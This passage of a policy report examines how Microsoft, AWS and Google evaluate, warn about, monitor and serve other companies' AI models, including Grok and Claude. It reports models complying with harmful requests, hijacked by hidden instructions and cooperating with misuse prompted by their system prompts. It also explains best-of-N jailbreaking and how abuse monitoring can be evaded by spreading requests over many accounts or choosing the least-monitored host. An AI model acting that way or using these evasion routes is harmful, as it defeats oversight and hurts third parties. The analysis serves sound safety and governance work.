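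A model can be "evaluated" and still do badly. In July 2025 Microsoft described direct models as having "undergone rigorous evaluation" and listed "Adherence to Microsoft's Responsible AI standards" among their characteristics. Its later documentation lists them as "subject to internal review" based on those standards. The newer wording fits better with what Microsoft found out about Grok, because it doesn't imply that every model met the standards.

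Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever kind of model they choose. A large insurer could probably do that, but a small business may not have anyone who knows how. Customers who choose an obscure community model most need a safety score, but they are the least likely to find one because Microsoft's public ranking of model safety gives priority to direct models.

### How Grok entered the catalogue

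In early 2025 Microsoft was adding other companies' models quickly. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and then pushed to have Grok 3 ready for a Microsoft conference in May. Çıtak (2025) describes this in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, which summarises reporting by The Verge.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, days after the Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. The release came without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out the following week. A host that depended on the developer's documentation would have had no safety report to read.

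Microsoft did its own red teaming throughout July. One source told The Verge that some of the early reports were "very ugly". In August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a small number of customers instead of a general launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, supplied some of the missing documentation. It included tests of whether the model would carry out malicious tasks and whether hidden instructions could hijack it.

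Test results may not have been the only reason for Microsoft's caution. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in the November comparison, not much better than Grok 4, yet Microsoft had added R1 unusually fast. Grok's pro-Hitler posts had reportedly caused a lot of concern inside Microsoft. A host may well apply stricter checks to a model that is already in the news for bad behaviour, but this does little to catch problems in unknown models.

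Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers in September. It announced that it had worked with xAI for a month to "enhance responsible design", that the model had gone through a set of safety tests, and that content filtering was on by default. It also warned that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model". Microsoft was more direct in its catalogue card, *Grok 4*, where it reported finding the model "less aligned" than the others it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. It said customers "should" use Microsoft's filter and add safety messages, which are instructions placed before the user's text.

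Microsoft did not label Grok 4 "generally available", meaning ready for production, until 27 February 2026, according to *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). The same post introduced Grok 4.1 Fast and warned that it might produce more explicit or harmful content than other models on Azure. This time Microsoft added its own safety prompt, which customers cannot disable. Microsoft's card for one variant, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, says the model is "less safe" than its other direct models and that the filter and safety messages are compulsory, but still lists the model as generally available.

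Grok 4.20 followed in April. The launch post, *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), repeats xAI's claims about the model's reliability and does not mention any adverse safety finding. Microsoft's catalogue card, *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, last updated in May 2026, does include one but attributes it to "Grok-4.1". Microsoft may have copied the paragraph from the older card. A customer reading the new card could not tell whether Microsoft had tested the new model and got the same result.

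Microsoft's model card *grok-4.3* says the company found Grok 4.3 "less safe" than its other direct models, with higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content, of material glorifying self-harm, and of successful jailbreaks. Microsoft requires customers to use the filter and safety messages, but adds that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

The warnings stopped with Grok 4.6, which Microsoft listed in August 2026. Microsoft's model card, *grok-4.6*, contains no safety finding and lists no required safeguards. The launch post, which Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models* reprints, gives the developer's benchmark results for coding and office work but none for safety. Customers can't tell from the card whether the model improved, Microsoft hadn't finished its evaluation, or Microsoft decided not to publish the result.

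| Card | Microsoft's safety finding | Filter and safety messages | Safety scores printed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Less aligned than other direct models | Recommended | None |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | None | Not mentioned as a condition | xAI's own |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning | Less safe than other direct models | Required | None |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | Less aligned, but the finding names Grok 4.1 | Recommended | None |
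| Grok 4.3 | Less safe than other direct models | Required | None |
| Grok 4.6 | None | Not mentioned | None |

### Why xAI's scores look better

Most of these cards print no safety scores, and several refer readers to a separate benchmark tab and a chart. The exception is Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, which gives results from the kinds of tests that xAI runs on its own models. In a refusal test, the model answered practically none of the harmful requests, for a rate of 0.00. It scored 0.08 on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out tasks such as fraud. It was dishonest in 47% of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and scored 85.2% on a set of questions about hazardous biology.

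xAI's results for Grok 4.20 also look reassuring to begin with. The model violated xAI's policy in 0.00 of ordinary harmful requests and in only 0.01 to 0.02 when a user tried a jailbreak. It seems odd that Microsoft should have had such a low opinion of the versions on either side of it.

A likely explanation is that the two companies count different things as failures. xAI trains its model to refuse requests with a "clear intent to violate the law" and tests it on requests that break xAI's own policy. A lot of hateful or sexual writing is legal in many countries, so a model could produce it on request without failing xAI's test and still do badly on Microsoft's. Outsiders also can't repeat xAI's test, because its requests are private.

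Microsoft's description of its own test is also confusing. On the Grok 4.3 card, Microsoft refers to a chart showing "significantly higher jailbreak success rates". But the chart uses HarmBench, which Microsoft runs without any attacks, according to its documentation. If so, the model gave harmful answers to direct requests, which is a more basic failure than giving them in response to a jailbreak.

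xAI reported that Grok 4.20 had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, and that hidden instructions hijacked it in about a third of attempts on another benchmark, AgentDojo. xAI also tested how the model responds to misuse encouraged by its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's text. The model cooperated in 32% of scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4, which xAI attributes to the newer model being better at following instructions. This should worry hosts because the customer usually writes the system prompt on a managed service.

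### Can a warning take the place of a refusal?

Microsoft sells a model that it describes as less safe than its others and lets customers decide whether to use it. There is a reasonable case for this. Other hosts also sell Grok, so a customer Microsoft refused could buy it elsewhere. Many uses, such as summarising contracts, carry little risk. Disclosing the findings in the model card also makes it easier for customers who read it to add more protection or pick another model.

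A warning's weakness is that it reaches only the customer. An insurer doesn't want its assistant to insult policyholders, so it has good reason to read the card and install the safeguards. But someone who wants a model that writes abuse could read the same card as a recommendation, and the people who receive the abuse will never see the card.

The required safeguards have a similar weakness, because a malicious customer won't write an effective safety message. Microsoft's filter would help more, as long as the customer can't turn it off or use the model without it, but a requirement in a model card is only a contractual rule unless Microsoft enforces it in software. The fixed safety prompt on Grok 4.1 shows that Microsoft can build a safeguard into the service, though a determined customer may be able to get the model to ignore it.

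Disclosure seems adequate for faults that mainly hurt the buyer, but not for faults that harm other people. To prevent those harms, a host needs a limit beyond which it will not sell a model. Microsoft must have applied something like this in August 2025, when it held Grok 4 back from most customers. But its model cards only compare Grok with other models, and give no score at which Microsoft would refuse to sell one. These comparisons would not show a decline in safety if every model in the catalogue became less safe together.

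### The same models at Amazon and Google

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched Grok 4.3 on Bedrock on 15 June 2026. AWS's *Grok 4.3* gives the model's price, regions and settings, and recommends it for work such as contract review and case law research. The document includes no safety evaluation or warning. AWS also offers the model in GovCloud, its separate set of regions for US government work.

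Google Cloud's pages are shorter still. Its *Grok 4.20* page lists the model as generally available from April 2026, and its *Grok 4.3* page lists that version as a preview from 27 May. Both give usage limits and a link to a separate model card, but no safety finding.

None of these pages names a test that the host ran or gives a policy on what another company's model must pass. Amazon and Google may well test models without describing the tests there. But a customer who compared the three hosts' pages for Grok 4.3 would find a warning only on Microsoft's, and might conclude that the model was safer on the other two. A host that tests a model and publishes a bad result therefore risks losing business to one that publishes nothing. This risk is probably the best argument for requiring all hosts to report the same tests.

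On its security blog, AWS advises companies to involve their security chiefs in choosing a model, because each one has different built-in guardrails. Its service terms of 1 October 2026 classify other developers' models on Bedrock as "Third-Party Content", according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* says that customers regularly ask for new models as soon as possible after release, and that Bedrock provides this. Microsoft took roughly two months to open Grok 4 to everyone, and a delay like that would put a host that competes on speed at a disadvantage.

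### When the developer decides who gets in

In spring 2026, Anthropic controlled the strictest access restriction in Microsoft's catalogue. Claude Mythos Preview was a "gated research preview", and Anthropic alone chose the customers. Microsoft's documentation says that Anthropic gave priority to defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in software so that someone can fix them. An attacker can use the same skill to break in, so whether the model was safe to sell depended on who the customer was, and testing its answers would not have settled that.

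Anthropic was in a good position to make that decision. It knew more than Microsoft about what the model could do, and it also ran the model, so it could cut off a customer who turned out to be a bad choice. A developer that hands its model over to a host would have to rely on the host to cut off such a customer.

But when a developer alone decides which customers get access, outsiders would find it hard to tell caution from an attempt to keep out a competitor, as they would with a host's removals. A developer could also approve customers too readily, since it earns money from them. Microsoft had not evaluated the model, so it had no test results of its own with which to question Anthropic's choices. An approval system might be more trustworthy if the developer chose customers under published criteria and the host could investigate complaints.

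### Whose models do frontier safety frameworks cover?

Large AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their most capable models for the ability to cause severe harm and what they will do if they find it. Amazon and Microsoft each have one and also sell other companies' most capable models.

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises to ensure that "frontier models developed by Amazon" do not expose capabilities that could create severe risks. That wording does not cover Grok, which Amazon offers on its Bedrock service. If an Amazon model and a Grok model had the same dangerous ability, the framework would require Amazon to act on its own model but not on Grok, even though it runs both on Bedrock.

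Microsoft's position is less clear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers weapons, offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft told the OECD in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that the governance framework applies to "the development and deployment of highly capable AI models". Selling Grok from Microsoft's own machines could count as deployment, but the findings on the Grok cards concern offensive content and jailbreaks, and include no verdict on any of the severe risks in the governance framework.

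Microsoft says it has not evaluated partner models, so it presumably has not assessed them under its framework either. These models include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought sensitive enough to approve customers individually. Anthropic has its own tests, but customers would be wrong to assume that Microsoft had also evaluated the model.

Microsoft has reviewed another company's frontier models before. In a 2023 policy document, it described a joint safety board with OpenAI, with processes dating from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or later deployment. This was an unusually close partnership, in which OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft could work with it during development. A host with dozens of suppliers, some of them competitors, would find it harder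 to get that access and would probably have to make it a condition of listing a model.

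## Who watches for misuse once a model is running?

Tests before listing show how a model behaves, but the host learns what customers want from it only after it goes on sale. Hosts look for misuse through abuse monitoring, in which software and sometimes staff examine prompts, outputs and account behaviour. A content filter checks one prompt or answer at a time and blocks it or lets it through, while monitoring can follow an account over days or weeks and can lead the host to close it. A repository can't monitor use this way because it never receives the prompts.

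### From a flagged prompt to a suspended account

Microsoft describes its process in more detail than Amazon or Google do, at least for the OpenAI models it sells. Suppose one of the insurer's policyholders spends an evening trying to make the website's assistant write threats to a neighbour. A classifier, a model trained to sort text or images into categories, labels each prompt and answer by type of harm and severity. Another program then uses the labels from across the insurer's account to score how often harmful material appears, how severe it is, and whether someone seems to be producing it on purpose. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score.

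If the pattern looks abusive, Microsoft may select a sample of the prompts and answers for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample first, and the monitoring system does not store the text that model reads. If the model is unsure or unavailable, a Microsoft employee may read the text, in which case the system stores a copy in the region where the customer set up the service. Microsoft says its reviewers look up individual requests by number, on specially secured computers and with a manager's approval. Reviewers for services in the European Economic Area work in that area.

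Once Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem, except in severe or repeated cases. If the customer does neither, Microsoft can suspend its access.

In this example the email goes to the insurer, which has to find the policyholder in its own logs, if it keeps any. Suspending the account would take the assistant away from every other policyholder, so Microsoft has good reason to ask questions first.

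Amazon's process ends in much the same way. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may email customers to ask how they use the service, and may suspend those that do not reply. It handles images of child sexual abuse separately. Software checks the images that customers send and receive, and AWS may block a request, look at the flagged image and report it to the authorities.

### What a check on single requests misses

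A short calculation shows why hosts want to look at more than one request at a time. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a model almost always refuses a certain dangerous request, but a slightly reworded version gets through with a probability of 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. An attacker writes a program that sends 500 versions. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

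1 − (0.995)^500 ≈ 0.92

If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 500 versions of one question to a model that refuses 99.5% of the time would have a 92% chance of getting an answer. A host that checked each request separately and kept no record would notice only a lot of refusals. A host that reviewed the account's traffic would find the 500 versions, which hardly any honest customer would send. Real attempts are not fully independent, since similar wordings tend to fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also send far more than 500.

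Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* cites this technique, known as best-of-N jailbreaking, as one reason to keep prompts for a while. Other attacks are spread across questions that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

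A host may not need to store the text to catch the first kind of attack. A running count of refusals for each account would probably reveal the 500 attempts, and it would contain nothing confidential. But the count would miss Houze's example, in which the model might not refuse anything. It would also be less likely to reveal the attack if the attacker spread the 500 requests evenly over 50 accounts. To connect those accounts, the host would have to keep something that shows how similar the prompts are.

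### Why most alarms are false

The other difficulty is that almost all requests are harmless. A host might handle 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive (these figures are also illustrative). A very good classifier might catch 99% of the abusive requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others.

- True alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If a person needed two minutes to judge each one, the host would need more than 40 people working eight-hour days to review one day's alarms. This is presumably why Microsoft has an AI model do the first review and brings in staff only for the doubtful cases.

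Grouping alarms by account helps a great deal. If the 100 abusive requests came from five accounts, each would set off about 20 alarms. An ordinary customer that sent 1,000 requests a day would set off about one, so the five would stand out. But a large business that sent a million requests a day would set off about 1,000 false alarms, and 20 real ones would be hard to find among them. Monitoring by account therefore works worst for the customers with the most end users. It is also likely to bother some honest customers repeatedly, such as a security company that keeps setting off the same classifier because it studies malware.

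### What each host keeps

Many business customers want zero data retention, meaning the host does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Whether they can get it depends on the host, the model, and sometimes the customer's contract. The rules changed several times during 2026. Those described here come from the companies' October and November documents unless an older date is given.

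Bedrock customers choose a data retention setting, but each model has a minimum. AWS's *Data retention* explains that if a customer chooses zero retention and calls a model that requires storage, Bedrock refuses the request. Claude Opus 4.8 requires no storage, so AWS keeps nothing, whatever the customer's setting. For OpenAI's models, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier flags. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

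Google Cloud has three sets of rules for storing prompts on its Agent Platform. For most of its own models, it stores prompts only after a classifier has found something suspicious, and may then keep them for up to 90 days. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Its software also turns them into "anonymized shingles", which usually means short overlapping fragments of text that a computer can compare to find near-copies. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for other companies' models that it calls "Advanced AI", which include all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of OpenAI models.

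For the rest of the partner and open models, Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default.

Microsoft's rules depend on who sells the model. The monitoring described above applies to models that Microsoft sells directly. Its current policy gives no time limit for storing prompts, but a Microsoft moderator told a customer that the limit was 30 days (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). For partner models that Microsoft runs, the documentation for the older version of Microsoft Foundry describes only the optional content filter and no system for tracking patterns of abuse. Anthropic does the monitoring for Claude.

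| Host and model | What it keeps | For how long | Who may examine it | Who may opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from flagged images | Not applicable | AWS, for flagged images only | Not needed |
| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS's software | Eligible customers, on request |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS's software, and staff if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's safeguards programme |
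| Foundry: models Microsoft sells directly | Samples chosen for human review | 30 days in 2025, no current figure | Microsoft's staff | Approved customers |
| Foundry: Claude Fable | All traffic | 30 days, with exceptions | Anthropic's software, and staff if flagged | Customers eligible for Anthropic's safeguards programme |
| Google: most of its own models | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | Google's staff | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
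| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google's software, and staff for customers on standard online terms | Master agreement exempts from human review only |
| Google: "Advanced AI" from other companies | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Google's and the developer's software, and Google's staff | Projects the developer approves |
| Google: other partner and open models | Nothing by default | Not applicable | Nobody by default | Not needed |

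The rules for monitoring OpenAI's newest models depend on which company hosts them. Google logs all of their traffic, AWS keeps only what a classifier flags, and Microsoft stores samples for human review. Someone planning to misuse one of these models could read the hosts' documents and choose the host where they are least likely to be caught.

A host's safety findings don't determine which models get the strictest monitoring either. Grok is missing from Google's "Advanced AI" list and from the models for which AWS says it stores prompts, although Microsoft warned that several versions were less safe than its other direct models. Inclusion seems to depend on how capable a model is and on what its developer asks for. Selecting models by capability makes sense for sophisticated cyberattacks, which need a capable model. It helps less against harassment or sexual abuse, because a weaker model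 that often fails to refuse harmful requests is enough for those.

Large customers can avoid monitoring most easily. Microsoft considers requests to change its monitoring only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. Google exempts customers that have negotiated a master agreement. Large customers often have their own security staff and a reputation to lose, but they are also likely to send huge volumes of traffic, where a few abusive requests are hardest to find.

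Microsoft can still use software to check an exempt customer's prompts as they arrive, without storing them, and can limit the account if it detects severe or repeated abuse. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but doesn't say by how much.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable, meant for wider use, has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. For both versions, and for future models of similar ability, Anthropic required that prompts and outputs be available for 30 days on every platform. Its staff could read a conversation only if someone had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Each time they read one, a log that reviewers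 could not alter would record it. After 30 days Anthropic would delete the data, except for any that an investigation or the law required it to keep. PYMNTS reports that flagged material can be kept for up to two years.

This was a big change for Bedrock's customers. Until then, model developers had never seen the prompts customers sent to their models on Bedrock, and many companies had chosen the service for that reason. AWS began offering the new models within minutes of Anthropic's announcement. AWS explained in its launch post that customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share" to use them, which allowed Bedrock to keep their data and share it with the developer. AWS warned at the bottom of the post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

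Anthropic told the same customers that the retained data "stays in your AWS environment". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out that both statements could be true if the data sat on Amazon's machines and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. But neither company had explained this in writing, so a bank trying to work out who could read its prompts had two official answers that appeared to contradict each other.

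Farris thought the location of the data mattered less than who had access to it. Anthropic had become a sub-processor, another company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf. A customer might therefore have to change its contracts, update the list of companies it shares data with, and check that it still had a legal basis for each use. Farris also worried that, because Anthropic is an American company, US authorities could make it hand over the data under the CLOUD Act.

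InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a German user who called the data-sharing requirement "a deal breaker". Another person, who handled health data, could share it only with companies that had signed a particular agreement. They had one with AWS but did not know whether Anthropic would sign one for data that came through Bedrock. Even Microsoft, which sold Claude to its own customers, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy.

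Some of the anger was about how AWS launched the setting. One command changed it for a whole account in a region, and security teams had no advance notice. AWS published instructions for turning sharing on before instructions for blocking it. AWS could have avoided these communication failures under any retention policy.

The first round lasted three days. On 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control order. Fable later became available again. It's unclear whether any customer's prompts reached Anthropic's staff through Bedrock in the meantime.

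In August Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It said the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. A week later OpenAI announced that it was testing a system, "Private Safety Processing", that would let customers keep zero retention. The text can stay on machines the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the prompts or answers.

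On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including large banks. A customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen password or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Eligible customers got zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready.

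By October AWS had also changed the arrangement for everyone else. It now kept the prompts and outputs itself, reviewed flagged traffic with its own staff, and shared none of it with Anthropic. By late November it called the old sharing setting "legacy" and said that turning it on would not send anything to a developer. This settled the contradiction over Bedrock and gave AWS a job it had not had with earlier Claude models. AWS had promised not to look at prompts, but it now read some of them because Anthropic had made that a condition of selling its model.

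In late November, Google Cloud still told customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic. But when Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta that month, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google ran the safeguards on its own platform and the data never left it. Google's documents may be out of date, or its arrangement may be different. Both accounts could be accurate, because the beta is only for eligible customers. AWS also runs the safeguards on its own platform, Bedrock. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come.

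In the beta, each alert produces a "Safety Case", a file that contains neither the prompts nor the answers. The customer's security team reads it and looks up the conversation in its own storage. Help Net Security writes in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank can staff that queue, and it also has good reason to take an alert seriously if an employee is misusing the model or an AI agent has broken into a database.

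The arrangement is weaker if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company using the model to attack a competitor would receive the warning about its own attack, and according to Help Net Security, nobody at Anthropic would read it. Anthropic protects against this mainly by deciding which organisations are eligible. OpenAI's design handles this case better in principle, because the warning goes to OpenAI, which could then cut the customer off. Attacks that use several customers' accounts may also be harder to detect when each customer holds its own data. Anthropic says its monitoring works across accounts, but does not say whether that includes accounts belonging to different companies.

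### When the customer's account is stolen

Misuse often comes from someone the customer doesn't know. A customer's software identifies itself to a host with an API key, a long password that it sends with each request. If a programmer leaves the key in code on a public website, anyone who finds it can use the model under the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to make illicit images with its OpenAI service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that they had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and calls the group Storm-2139.

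According to Microsoft, some members wrote tools to bypass the service's safeguards, others sold access to them, and the buyers made the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Members began blaming one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft presented this as a sign that legal action works, although it also said "no disruption is complete in one day".

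Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, so a large number got past the safeguards. It's hard to judge how well the company's monitoring worked, because it has not said how long the group had been active when Microsoft noticed the misuse or what revealed it.

The complaint also describes three people who broke into the service but did not appear to make anything that violated Microsoft's rules. A classifier for harmful content is not designed to flag them. To catch them, a host has to notice unusual account activity, such as requests suddenly arriving from another country or at ten times the usual rate. Some of the defendants' tools also worked with other companies' AI services, and one appeared to use stolen Google keys, so each host could see only part of what the group was doing.

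Thefts like these have since become expensive for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen access to AI models and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day. The victims used several hosts and included banks, retailers, technology companies and transport firms.

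Checking a customer's identity when it opens an account doesn't stop a thief from using its stolen key later, because the customer is genuine. If the customer has zero retention, the thief's prompts aren't stored either. Anthropic uses stolen credentials as an argument for monitoring traffic, and it is a good one, but much of that monitoring can be done without anyone's prompts. A host already records each account's usage for billing, so it could warn a customer about an unusual jump in spending, or pause the account, without storing any prompts.

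### Confidentiality against detection

A hospital or law firm that uses a hosted model may have a legal duty to keep its records confidential, and a hacker could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it. But people harmed by misuse, such as the women in Storm-2139's images, have no contract with the host and no say in how long it keeps its logs. If customers alone chose the retention period, hosts would compete to offer the shortest one, as Anthropic worried in August.

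The settlements of autumn 2026 suggest that hosts can reduce the conflict considerably. They can have software read the text without letting staff see it, leave the text with the customer, or keep only counts and scores. But each option makes it harder to check whether an alarm was right. An employee of the host who reads a flagged conversation can clear a novelist whose villain makes threats, while a score shows only that the text looked threatening. If the customer checks the alarm, the host has to trust the customer's answer.

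Outsiders can only guess how much misuse a given monitoring rule catches, because none of the monitoring policies of Amazon, Microsoft or Google gives the number of accounts flagged, the number suspended or the share of alarms that were false. Anthropic argues that 30 days of data are essential and may well be right, but nobody outside the company can compare how many attacks it would catch with 30 days of data, seven or none. Even a full count of suspensions would leave out the misuse that nobody noticed. A host could estimate how much it misses by having testers misuse the service from ordinary-looking accounts and recording how many its staff find. The monitoring policies of Amazon, Microsoft and Google include no results from such a test.

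## Is the model a host serves the one that was tested?

The model a host runs can differ from the one in the safety tests its customers read, even if the host monitors those customers closely. A safety score applies to one copy of a model, running on particular machines with particular settings. Another host may sell a model under the same name but run it quite differently.

A model's name usually refers to a file of weights, but the customer buys a service built around that file. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts of the same open-weight models in late 2025, using data from their company's routing service, AI Ping. The hosts differed in how much text they accepted, which features worked and how they reported errors. The study did not measure safety, but several things that vary between hosts can affect it.

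### Same weights, different behaviour

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion of them takes up about 140 gigabytes. A host can save money by rounding each weight to 4 bits, called quantization, which shrinks the model to about 35 gigabytes. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so nearly every calculation comes out slightly different. Most answers will hardly change. But a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model was almost equally likely to begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", a small rounding error could turn a refusal into a set of instructions.

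A host also controls the text around the user's prompt. It may add a system prompt, and it has to apply the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from vLLM, a popular program for running models, covers faulty tool use in Kimi K2, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It advises people to use copies of the model with recently updated templates. A host that had downloaded the files earlier and never refreshed them would be running the right weights with an outdated template.

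*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much serving software affects a model's results by running five open-weight models on six programs, keeping each model's weights, the prompts and the chips the same. A small DeepSeek reasoning model answered 78.5% of a set of school maths problems correctly on the reference program and 61.9% on another, Ollama. Much of the gap came from two hidden Ollama defaults. One added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, and the other penalised the model for repeating itself, which is a handicap in step-by-step arithmetic.

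The researchers also tried jailbreaks on two of the models. The success rate against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on which program ran it, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted well on all of them. A safety result may therefore hold across programs for one model but not for another, and a host can't tell which without testing again. The researchers used laboratory installations, so the figures don't describe any commercial host, but commercial hosts use the same kind of software.

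Filters can make a bigger difference than any of this. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to biology prompts, found that Anthropic's refusals nearly all carried the same reason code. It took this as a sign of standard refusal templates, and attributed the effect to how people access the model, not to its weights. If that is right, a host that ran the same weights without the safeguards used on that access route could get far fewer refusals. Grok 4.3 may differ between hosts in this way, since Microsoft requires customers to use its filter with the model and AWS's page for the model mentions no such requirement.

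A host may also be running an old version. Li and colleagues found that customers kept using models such as Qwen2.5-72B after newer releases came out, possibly because they had already tested their software with the older models. This does no harm if everyone knows which version they have. But if a developer fixes a weakness in new weights and a host keeps serving the old ones under a name without a date, customers will assume they have the fix.

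### A statistical test of identity

Outsiders can't inspect a host's machines, but they can compare its answers with those of the original model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. An auditor runs prompts through the developer's published weights, then sends the same prompts to the host's endpoint, the internet address where it serves the model. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two sets of answers from the same model will differ. The auditor therefore tests whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

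To compare two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same character. Call the average count *a* for pairs within the reference pile, *b* for pairs within the host's pile, and *c* for pairs with one answer from each. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the distance between the piles is

distance = a + b − 2c

If answers match at 120 positions on average, whichever piles they come from, the distance is 120 + 120 − 240 = 0. If answers from different piles match at only 100 positions on average, the distance rises to 120 + 120 − 200 = 40. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle all the answers, deal them into two new piles, measure the distance again, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the distances between shuffled piles, the auditor rejects the idea that both original piles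 came from the same model.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantizing them. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it caught the typical alteration 77% of the time. In summer 2024 they used it on 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models at nine hosts. They failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights.

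Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks AI and Replicate. All those that Gao and colleagues tested from Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. One of Perplexity's Llama models was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of these services have changed since, so the results don't show which host is more faithful today.

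A failed test does not show what caused the failure or whether the change made the model less safe. Crude rounding could cause a failure, but so could a hidden system prompt telling the model to be careful. A pass doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, either. Together AI, one of only two hosts that disclosed changes of this kind, reported using quantization, yet all its endpoints passed.

### Honest variation and partial substitution

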